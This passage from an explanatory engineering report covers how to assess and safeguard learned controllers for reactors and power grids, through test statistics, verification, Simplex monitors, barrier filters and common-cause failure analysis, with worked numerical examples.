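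Suppose the thousand controllers run batteries on one grid. A dip in frequency reaches all of them at the same moment, so it is closer to one test than to a thousand. In the worst case, where the controllers always face identical conditions, 3.4 years of operation are worth only 30,000 hours. The bound is then 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times weaker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) builds this kind of doubt into the calculation by asking how confident the assessor is that one failure makes the next more likely. (Errors that identical controllers share also matter for the failure of a whole grid, which is a separate question.)

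The hours must also cover the right conditions. If storms make up 1% of the time, then 30 million hours include 300,000 stormy ones, and the bound for storms alone is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The failure rate in storms could therefore be a hundred times the overall bound. For this reason, *CUBICS*, a 2026 paper on machine-learned components, points to methods that let the failure rate depend on the environment, though its examples come from self-driving cars.

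Ladkin insists that past and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution. He gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no operation in this mode. A new customer's use matches those records except that its equipment occasionally sends that combination, and the software then fails.

Somebody must also notice and record every failure, which is hard when people or other systems step in. Suppose an operator at the ENEOS plant had stopped the controller during one of its unfamiliar valve movements. The record would show a safe plant, but not whether the controller had been about to cause trouble. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a monitor that can make a car brake.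 If the car brakes and no crash follows, the assessor has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked, and the simulation may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad mainly study records that count failures without distinguishing between types. In one of their examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, twice intervening when it shouldn't and twice failing to intervene when it should. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor might try to be careful by making a pessimistic assumption about which types they were. They found that this can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the reactor, the same log could combine needless shutdowns, which cost money, with failures to shut down that could burst the tank.

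Retraining produces a different controller, so the count of operating hours starts again. If an owner retrains a thousand controllers every month, each version gathers about 730,000 hours. Even with no failures and full independence, the bound on the dangerous failure rate never falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A rate that high would mean a dangerous failure about every ten days across the thousand controllers. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

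### Can other evidence shorten the test?

Before a controller is assessed, its owner already knows how the supplier built it, how it performed in simulation and how similar controllers have behaved. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use this knowledge as evidence without overstating it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and it also applies to the reactor.

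Suppose the designers aimed for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an assessor is 90% sure that they achieved it but has no other opinion about the rate. The method looks for the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. It puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above 10⁻⁷, where an unacceptable controller is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *T* failure-free hours, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ is then at least

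0.9 e^(−10⁻⁹*T*) / [0.9 e^(−10⁻⁹*T*) + 0.1 e^(−10⁻⁷*T*)]

This reaches 95% after about 7.5 million hours, a quarter of the 30 million that the simple bound requires. If the assessor had been only 10% sure at the start, reaching 95% would take 52 million hours. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked how many miles without a death would show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation gave 275 million miles, and theirs gave 69 million with the strong initial belief and 476 million with the weak one.

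So the assessor needs good grounds for being 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from simpler safety subsystems, which engineers can check by ordinary methods, so that the confidence rests mostly on the parts that aren't learned. A supplier's track record helps less than one might hope. If nothing else is known, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives a supplier whose ten previous products all met their safety target an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding with the next.

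The Bayesian method can reduce the testing needed after retraining, but only if the assessor trusts the new version. Suppose one version has driven 69 million good miles, and the assessor is 99% sure that an updated version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the update then needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version drove. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case chance that the software will run without failure in future, which owners may find more useful.

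Simulation is another shortcut because it can run much faster than a plant. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 360 million decisions in 30 million hours. If a computer can simulate and check each one in a tenth of a second, a thousand computers need only ten hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that slow systems can be tested this way. They calculated that software that acts once a day could be tested to their aircraft standard in about 1.3 years. However, they warned that slower systems usually need more computing per decision and that checking each answer also takes time. Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. The harder problem now is making the simulated decisions as varied as real ones and making the simulated plant behave like the real one.

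Engineers can also concentrate a simulation on the dangerous cases. In a method called importance sampling, the computer runs these cases more often than they really occur and gives each run less weight. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and makes up half of the runs, each of those runs counts for 1/500. Almada and colleagues used this method on faults in 329 lines. About 5.6% of the simulated faults overloaded some equipment, but fewer than 0.3% caused overloads totaling more than ten seconds. Importance sampling took about 8 hours to estimate how often these longer overloads occurred, compared with 15 hours for ordinary random sampling. It was five times as fast as random sampling at estimating how often any overload occurred, so its advantage was smaller for the rarer event.

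Another method is to find the most likely way for the grid to fail. Demand and generation vary around their forecasts, and some combinations leave the grid with no stable voltage. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) uses an optimisation program to find the most probable of these combinations. If it lies four standard deviations from the forecast, the chance of collapse is roughly 3 in 100,000, and a correction for the shape of the stability boundary improves the estimate. On test systems, the estimates approached those from random sampling as collapse became rarer.

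Neither study included a learned controller. To apply these methods to one, engineers would need a simulator that reproduces the controller's failures, including any caused by differences between the simulator and the plant. Almada and colleagues say that more samples reduce the statistical error in their own results but do not correct a wrong model.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether the software needs such a low failure rate. For a learned controller, that depends on what else can keep its mistakes from causing an accident.

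### What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Each test checks one input. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a range. For the reactor, the statement might be that the controller opens the cooling valve at least 50% whenever the thermometer reads between 90 and 100 °C. In general, if *f* is the network, *X* the set of inputs and *F* the set of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to prove that *f*(*x*) lies in *F* for every *x* in *X*.

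A very small network is enough to show how this works. Let *x* be the number of degrees above 80, so that *x* lies between 10 and 20. The first layer has two units, each of which puts out zero instead of a negative number:

*a* = max(0, *x* − 5) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 12)

The second layer turns these into the valve opening in percent:

*v* = 30 + 5*a* − 3*b*

The simplest method passes the range of *x* through one layer at a time. Here *a* lies between 5 and 15, and *b* lies between 0 and 8. These ranges allow an opening as low as 30 + 25 − 24 = 31%, so the method fails to prove the statement. But the statement is true, and the real minimum is 55%, at *x* = 10. The calculated minimum is too low because it combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, which no single temperature can produce.

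One remedy is to split the range. The same calculation then gives a minimum of 55% for *x* between 10 and 12, 53% between 12 and 16, and 61% between 16 and 20. All three are above 50%, which proves the statement. Another remedy is to pass formulas through the layers instead of ranges. Between 12 and 20 both units are active, so the opening simplifies to 41 + 2*x*. That gives a minimum of 65% without further splitting.

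Practical tools combine the two. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that passes linear bounds through the layers and uses graphics processors to check many parts of the range in parallel. Large networks are still hard to verify, because each unit that may be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. Fifty such units could in principle produce about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good bounds rule out most of these, but the bounds become looser as a network grows.

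*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) verified networks for test grids with 57 to 793 buses. The networks receive the demand at each bus and estimate the cheapest way to run the generators within the limits on voltage, generator output and line current. An ordinary optimisation program can do this, but more slowly.

The researchers compared two designs. In the first, a network predicts the generator settings and a conventional solver calculates the rest of the grid's state. The solver works by repeated approximation, so a verifier cannot easily pass bounds through it. In the second, a network predicts two numbers for the voltage at each bus, or 1,586 outputs for the largest grid, and fixed formulas give the remaining quantities. To check the current on one line, for example, the verifier needs only the four numbers for the buses at either end.

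Giraud and colleagues also added the worst-case violations to the quantity that training minimises, so the networks learned to keep them small. They report a substantial reduction in these violations and the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this kind on large test grids. Verification here means knowing the worst violation that any demand in the chosen range can cause, which is not always zero.

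Another weakness of the network that predicts voltages is that those voltages may imply a slightly different demand from the one it received. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the grid, which would be 100 megawatts on a 10,000-megawatt grid. A 793-bus grid is also fairly small, since the largest real interconnections have tens of thousands of buses.

A network of this kind proposes settings for one moment and doesn't respond to what happens next. To prove that a controller keeps a reactor safe over time, the verifier also needs equations for the reactor. The tutorial covers two standard proofs. In one, engineers find a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that shrinks at every step until the process settles at its target. In the other, they find a boundary around a set of safe states and show that the controller never lets the process cross it.

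A proof for the reactor might show that at 90 °C, the reaction raises the temperature by 4 degrees per minute and cooling with the valve at 50% lowers it by 5, so the temperature falls by 1 degree per minute. But if scale in the pipes cuts the cooling to 3.5 degrees per minute, the temperature rises by half a degree per minute. The proof assumes clean pipes, so it is still correct but doesn't apply to this reactor.

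Littlewood and Strigini saw this as the more fundamental of two problems with proofs. The other is that proofs can contain mistakes, which they expected better tools to deal with. Engineers can reduce the mismatch by proving the statement for a range of reactors, for example those with 70% to 100% of the original cooling. In this example the attempt would fail, but the designers would at least learn that the valve must open further. However, the range covers only the changes that somebody thought of. And since the statement is about what the thermometer reads, it gives no protection when the thermometer is wrong.

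### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It covers what could go wrong, how often each safeguard may fail, and the reasons for believing each will stay within that limit. It also lists the assumptions made about the plant and the changes that would require a reassessment.

Suppose the reactor's owner claims that overheating will burst the tank less than once in a million years. The owner might allow the controller to let the temperature reach 100 °C once in ten years, the automatic shutdown to fail one time in 1,000, and the relief valve to fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, multiplying the figures gives one burst in a million years.

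A learned controller doesn't change the list of dangers much, since a tank can overheat no matter what moves the valve, and the owner can still decide how often the controller may fail. It is harder to show that the controller meets that limit. Reviewers of an ordinary program can trace each requirement to the instructions that carry it out, but a neural network has no such instructions, so they have to rely on test hours and proofs instead. Supporting even the modest claim of one failure in ten years would take 30 failure-free years with a single controller, or a great deal of trust in other evidence.

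The weakest step in a safety case is usually the inference from the evidence to the real plant. This inference is sound only if the test conditions were typical, the simulator was accurate, and the equipment has not changed since. Any of these assumptions can be false without any visible sign. The safety case must also remain valid after retraining, and an owner who updates the controller every few months may never finish gathering evidence about one version before the next replaces it.

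Safety engineers have begun to address this. Salako and Muhammad point to an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which the people writing a safety case list its "defeaters", the reasons a claim might be false, and keep updating the case as evidence arrives. For a learned controller, that list would start with the failures described above.

Listing the doubts about a safety claim doesn't remove them, and even a small chance that the claim is wrong can account for most of the risk. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have a rate of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong.

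Long operation without surprises lowers this figure, as does a backup claim that still holds if the main one fails. If there were proof that even a badly assessed airliner has a rate no worse than 10⁻⁴, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. The reactor has a natural backup claim, because the separate shutdown at 100 °C should work however badly the controller behaves. A backup claim is harder to find for a grid, where disconnecting equipment can itself cause a blackout.

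## Can a simple safety layer make up for a controller that cannot be shown to be safe?

A safety layer can mostly make up for a reactor controller that cannot be shown to be safe, as long as the layer has its own sensors, acts early enough and is simple enough to verify. This is less clear for a power grid, because a grid has no harmless state to fall back to.

Engineers already build safe systems around parts they cannot verify. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients dose themselves with morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify how a patient will use the button, so the pump has to prevent an overdose however often they press it.

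*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. A small checking program stops the fast one from adding, deleting or altering items, gives it a time limit and checks that its output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the list always ends up correctly sorted even if the fast program is full of errors.

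A valve position is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. But the checker only has to test whether a simpler controller could still bring the reactor back to a safe state afterwards.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 paper, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that decides which controller operates the equipment.

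Suppose the reactor must not exceed 95 °C. The simple controller can only start an emergency cooling pump, which takes a minute to have any effect. With the ordinary cooling valve closed, the contents heat up by 4 °C per minute, so the simple controller can keep the reactor within the limit if it takes over at 91 °C, but not at 92 °C. Its recoverable region is the set of states from which it can succeed. If the monitor checks the temperature every 30 seconds, the reactor can warm by 2 °C between checks, so the monitor has to hand control to the simple controller as soon as a reading exceeds 89 °C. If it misses one check, the handover may come at 93 °C, and the temperature will then peak at 97 °C.

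The monitor can be less cautious if it also checks the learned controller's next action. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that predicts the effect of each proposed action over the next control period. It hands over control if the system could become unsafe during that period or be outside the recoverable region at the end of it. At 90 °C, such a monitor would hand over control if the learned controller proposed closing the valve, but not if it proposed keeping the valve half open.

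Damare and colleagues tested their design on a simulated microgrid (a small grid that can run on its own) with up to three energy sources. A neural network controlled the voltage, with a droop controller as the backup. The voltage stayed within its limits even when the researchers attacked the neural network. To avoid constant switching, the monitor returned control to the neural network only when the system seemed likely to stay safe for several more periods.

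Constantly switching between two controllers can make a system unstable. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, and about delays in passing data between the two. They tested Simplex on real hardware, a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the backup prevented failures caused by the neural network. The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and backup ran in a separate compartment of the same chip, so that a crash or a hacker on the Linux side could not affect them. Sha likewise requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

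Simplex also reduces performance somewhat, because the learned controller may only operate where engineers have proved that the backup can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to enlarge this region for a mobile robot. Their monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, almost 150 times as long. Even the worst case took less than a tenth of the robot's control period, but a designer who looked only at the average could build a monitor that sometimes misses its deadline.

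The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight-control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses rules from the older Boeing 747. Sha recommends that the normal software keep the aircraft within the conditions the older rules can handle.

Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, also bears on whether many controllers are safer than one. According to Foo's slides on the paper, dividing the development effort among different versions of a program can make the system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture. The number and variety of the versions matter less than having one simple, reliable part that can keep the critical functions going.

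### Correcting individual actions

A shield leaves the learned controller in charge but checks each action it proposes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts shields with Simplex, which replaces the whole controller. The shield simulates the result of the proposed action or looks it up in a table prepared in advance. If the result is within the limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield substitutes one it has classed as safe.

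A control barrier function makes the smallest correction that keeps the equipment safe. Engineers first define a safety margin *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the equipment. The margin is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If *f*(*x*, *u*) is how fast the state changes under action *u*, the action must satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal.

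For the reactor, the margin is *h* = 95 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the reaction adds 4 degrees per minute and each percent of valve opening *v* removes 0.1 degrees per minute. The margin then changes by 0.1*v* − 4 degrees per minute. With α = 0.5 per minute, the condition becomes

0.1*v* − 4 ≥ −0.5(95 − *T*), so *v* ≥ 40 − 5(95 − *T*)

The filter allows any valve position at temperatures up to 87 °C. The valve must be at least 15% open at 90 °C, 30% at 93 °C and 40% at 95 °C. If the learned controller sets the valve to 10% at 90 °C, the filter raises it to 15%, but it leaves a setting of 25% unchanged.

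At 95 degrees a 40% opening removes heat exactly as fast as the reaction adds it, so the temperature cannot rise further. This holds for any learned controller, so the owner does not have to redo the safety argument after retraining. But Jäger and colleagues point out that such filters can cause chattering, where the valve moves rapidly back and forth.

### How much do the layers reduce the risk?

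Behind the learned controller, the reactor still has its automatic shutdown and its relief valve. Engineers call the multiplication from the reactor's safety case a layers-of-protection analysis. Suppose the controller again makes one dangerous error in ten years, but the shutdown now fails one time in 100, as the relief valve does:

0.1 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵ accidents per year

That is one accident in 100,000 years. To show by testing that the controller alone was this safe, the owner would have to run it for about 300,000 years without a failure. With the two layers behind it, 30 years without a failure would be enough.

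Now suppose the controller has learned that running hot saves water, and it pushes the temperature to the shutdown limit ten times a year. The same multiplication gives 10⁻³ accidents per year, or one every 1,000 years. The risk is a hundred times higher with the same safety equipment.

The multiplication is also no longer valid, because the shutdown's 1 in 100 chance of failure applies only if it rarely has to act. Suppose the shutdown develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and engineers test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months, so the shutdown is out of order 1% of the time. If the controller needs the shutdown ten times a year, the next need will usually come within weeks of a fault developing, long before the next test. Nearly every fault then causes a failed shutdown, about once in 50 years. With a relief valve that fails one time in 100, an accident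 happens about once in 5,000 years.

In this case the multiplication overestimated the risk. It can also underestimate it, for instance if frequent shutdowns wear out the equipment. The standard IEC 61508 therefore treats a safety function as rarely used only if it has to act at most once a year. If it has to act more often, the hourly limits apply.

An owner needs to know how often the learned controller relies on its safety layers, but the published accounts of Google's and Yokogawa's controllers don't include this. A barrier filter at 95 °C would stop most temperature excursions before they reached the shutdown at 100 °C.

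### Shared sensors and wrong models

The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose one in ten of the controller's dangerous errors happens because the thermometer is stuck, and the shutdown uses the same thermometer. In those cases the shutdown never acts, which leaves only the relief valve:

0.01 per year × 1 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁴ accidents per year

These cases alone are ten times as frequent as all the accidents in the original estimate. A barrier filter that used this thermometer would also fail, because with the reading stuck at 80, it would calculate a margin of 15 degrees and let the valve close while the reactor overheated. Giving the safety layer its own thermometer removes this link, but not the other hidden links that HSE asks designers to look for.

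Safety layers that predict the future also depend on a model of the plant. If scale in the pipes cuts the cooling by 30%, the 40% valve opening at 95 °C is no longer enough to hold the temperature there. The temperature keeps rising, and the filter opens the valve further as it rises. If the learned controller always outputs a smaller opening than the filter requires, the temperature settles at about 98.4 °C, which is 3.4 degrees over the limit but below the 100 °C shutdown.

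The engineers could design the filter for scaled pipes from the start. It would then require the valve to be 21% open at 90 °C instead of 15%, and 57% open at 95 °C instead of 40%. While the pipes are clean, this wastes cooling water and overrides some harmless actions. Too much caution in the shutdown system does more harm, because a needless shutdown stops production and restarting a chemical plant carries its own risks.

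### Can engineers prove that the safety layer works?

The reactor's barrier filter fits on one line:

*v* = max(proposed opening, 40 − 5(95 − *T*))

Unlike a large neural network, the filter has only two cases to check, and its proof is a few steps of algebra. But it runs on a computer with an operating system, sensor drivers and network software. If a malformed message crashes that computer, the filter stops working even though its formula is correct.

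Proving that the software around a controller is correct used to take an enormous amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that 239 small programs, which engineers already used to test the libraries, each finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed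 internal check for any input under 64 megabytes.

The owner does not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). However, the checker does not verify that the engineers chose the right statement to prove.

Later projects have extended the method to other processors and to more ambitious properties. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about the behaviour of an entire program on x86 processors, which are far more widely used than the RISC-V type in Anthropic's project. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million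 lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines define the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

A plant owner could now reasonably ask a supplier for similar proofs about the software around a safety layer, such as a proof that no message from the learned controller can crash the monitor. That would support Sha's requirement that the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one. But the October proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, and a monitor usually has to read sensors, receive messages and meet deadlines all at once.

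The proofs also don't show whether the learned controller chooses good valve positions. If an engineer typed 98 instead of 89 as the handover temperature, the monitor could be proven never to crash and still hand over control too late. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. For a reactor, the model includes the pipes, the pump and the chemistry, which no proof checker can inspect.

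### A grid has no harmless off switch

Unlike the reactor's safety layer, a grid's cannot fall back on a shutdown. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, because an overloaded line will eventually disconnect itself.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on simulated grids. At each step, a learned controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulated the next step, and if the controller's action would overload a line, replaced it with "do nothing". In the hardest test, on a 14-bus grid, Malik removed a line at the start of each run and counted how many of 200 steps the grid survived, averaged over 20 runs.

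| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading, as a share of the limit | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | none |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the survival time of the ordinary learned controller, but lines still exceeded their limits by 14%, probably because the shield could only respond by doing nothing, which can leave a line overloaded after an outage. The two-level controller, whose upper level learned broader goals for the layout of the network, survived every run, and its shield rarely acted. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from better decisions, which a shield cannot provide.

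On a larger grid with 118 buses, the ordinary learned controller kept the grid running for all 200 steps without a shield, and adding one raised the peak loading from 88% to 91%. The study reports the shield's threshold inconsistently, as 100% of a line's limit in one place and 98% in another. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the grid, so its model was far more accurate than it would be on a real grid.

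In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) gave the safety layer a better fallback than doing nothing. The learned controller is a decision transformer, which uses the kind of neural network found in language models to predict the next action from recent history and a target score. It sets the output of power plants, as automatic generation control does today. It learned from 12 simulated hours of an ordinary controller running a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America.

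Each proposal must pass two checks. The first estimates how the change would affect the flow on each of 233 lines, and takes about 2 milliseconds. The second treats the whole grid as one spinning machine and simulates the next second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where relays begin to disconnect customers in this model, or would change by more than 0.5 Hz per second. If either check fails, ordinary automatic generation control takes over for that step.

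In 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the safety layer overrode 0.78% of the learned controller's actions. But the simulator balances supply and demand at every step, which keeps the frequency close to normal whichever controller is used. The lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz with the learned controller and the same with the ordinary one. The runs therefore cannot show that the safety layer prevented a frequency collapse.

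Shamseldein trained the controller on a version of the grid in which wind turbines replaced 14 of the 48 conventional generators, and also tested it on the original grid, which has more inertia. There, the safety layer overrode 99.9% of the controller's actions. The grid stayed within its limits, but ordinary control had replaced the learned controller almost entirely, so the owner would have gained nothing from it.

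The checks also do not cover voltage collapse. They use a model with one spinning machine, so they cannot detect groups of generators swinging against each other, an oscillation that can split a grid. Shamseldein tried to test the loss of each of 20 major lines, but in 19 cases the power-flow calculation failed to find a solution. The study did not test delayed or corrupted readings.

When the safety layer rejects an action, automatic generation control takes over as the fallback. But Shamseldein uses a learned controller because frequency on low-inertia grids can change too fast for automatic generation control. If a real grid needs a learned controller for that reason, the fallback will be least effective when the grid most needs it.

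Local droop control, which Damare and colleagues used as their backup, responds much faster and needs no messages from a central computer. A grid could give every battery its own learned controller and droop backup. But if all the monitors had the same badly chosen threshold, one disturbance could make thousands of batteries switch to their backups at the same moment.

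## Does dividing control among many controllers make failure less likely?

Dividing control among many controllers makes it less likely that a whole grid or factory fails at once, as long as the controllers don't fail for the same reason. It doesn't make failures rarer overall unless one controller can take over from another.

The island grid described earlier shows why people expect many controllers to be safer. Under central control, the gas plant and the battery both depend on one computer and the cables to it. If each has its own droop controller, they don't need the central computer or its cables. Separate controllers also limit the damage a fault can do. A faulty central computer can shut down all 30 megawatts of capacity, while a faulty battery controller can withdraw only 10.

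### A hundred zones instead of one

Suppose one controller runs a grid of 100 equal zones and has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If it fails, all 100 zones lose power, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 zone per year. If each zone instead has its own controller, also with a 1% chance of failing in any year, the expected loss is still 100 × 0.01 = 1 zone per year.

The pattern of failures is very different, though. If the zone controllers fail independently, the chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even five or more failures would happen in only about one year in 290. But the chance that at least one zone fails is

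1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The owner now has frequent small failures instead of a rare disaster. This is better if damage grows faster than the size of the failure, as it usually does in a blackout. When one zone loses power, its neighbours can send electricity and repair crews, and ambulances can drive to a hospital that still has power. None of this help is available if the whole grid fails, and operators have to restart it from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity.

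If damage equals the square of the number of zones affected, for example, the single controller causes an expected 0.01 × 100² = 100 units of damage per year. The zone controllers together cause about 2, because in most years with a failure, only one or two zones fail.

Dividing control among many controllers makes a production line more likely to stop. If a product has to pass through 100 stations in a row, one failed station stops the line. If each controller independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that a controller failure stops the line that year is 1% with a single controller and 63% with one at each station. To get back to 1%, each station's controller would have to fail only about once in 10,000 years. Stocks of half-finished parts between the stations help, but only until they run out.

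These sums assume that a zone controller is as reliable as the central one. It may be more reliable, because its job is simpler. But an owner buying a hundred may choose cheaper ones, and technicians installing a hundred have more chances to get a setting wrong. If each has a 2% chance of failing instead of 1%, the expected loss doubles. The sums also assume that a failure in one zone does not cascade into others.

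### Backups and shared causes

Redundant controllers make failure rarer. Suppose a controller is out of order 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it, and a second, equally reliable controller can take over its whole job. If they fail independently, both are out of order 1 time in 10,000.

However, both controllers can fail from a single cause, such as a failed power supply, a bad software update or a wrong setting that a technician entered on both. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes the nuclear industry's definition of a common-cause failure: two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or nearly so, as a direct result of a shared cause.

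Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508 suggests. Let *p* be the chance that a controller is out of order, and β the fraction of that chance that comes from causes that disable every controller. The shared cause then has a chance of β*p*, and each controller has a further chance of (1 − β)*p* of failing by itself. All *n* controllers are out of order if the shared cause occurs or if each one fails by itself. For small *p*, the chance of this is about

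*P* = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

With *p* = 1/100, β = 10% and two controllers, *P* = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925, which is more than ten times as high as 1 in 10,000. Adding controllers shrinks only the second term, so *P* can never fall below β*p*, which is 1 in 1,000 here. Backups can therefore reduce the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β = 10 compared with a single controller.

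| Number of controllers | All out of order, no shared causes | All out of order, 1% of failures shared | All out of order, 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| Lower limit | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Once there are two controllers, the owner gains more from removing shared causes of failure than from buying a third. Cutting β from 10% to 5% lowers the chance that both fail to about 1 in 1,700, which no number of controllers could reach at 10%. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, distinguishes root causes from coupling factors. If a flood destroys two controllers in the same basement, the flood is the root cause and their shared location is the coupling factor. The owner can't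 prevent the flood but can remove the coupling factor by moving one controller upstairs.

This crude model assumes that a shared cause disables every controller, but it might disable two and leave a third working. A third controller may therefore reduce the chance of failure more than the table indicates. Estimating β from failure records or checklists also takes some judgement, and a new learned controller has no failure records.

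Shared causes also weaken the case for zones. If 10% of each zone controller's failures come from a cause that disables all 100 controllers, the whole grid fails about once in 1,000 years. That is a tenth as often as with one central controller, but far from "effectively zero". If damage grows with the square of the number of zones, the expected damage is about 12 units per year instead of 2.

### Can separate teams avoid the same mistakes?

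Unlike two pumps of the same model, which usually wear out at different times, two copies of the same program give the same wrong answer whenever they receive the same readings. For software faults, β, the share of failures that affect all copies at once, is therefore close to 100%. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

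Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. Once each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

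Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, when the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, some students checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for such mistakes. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

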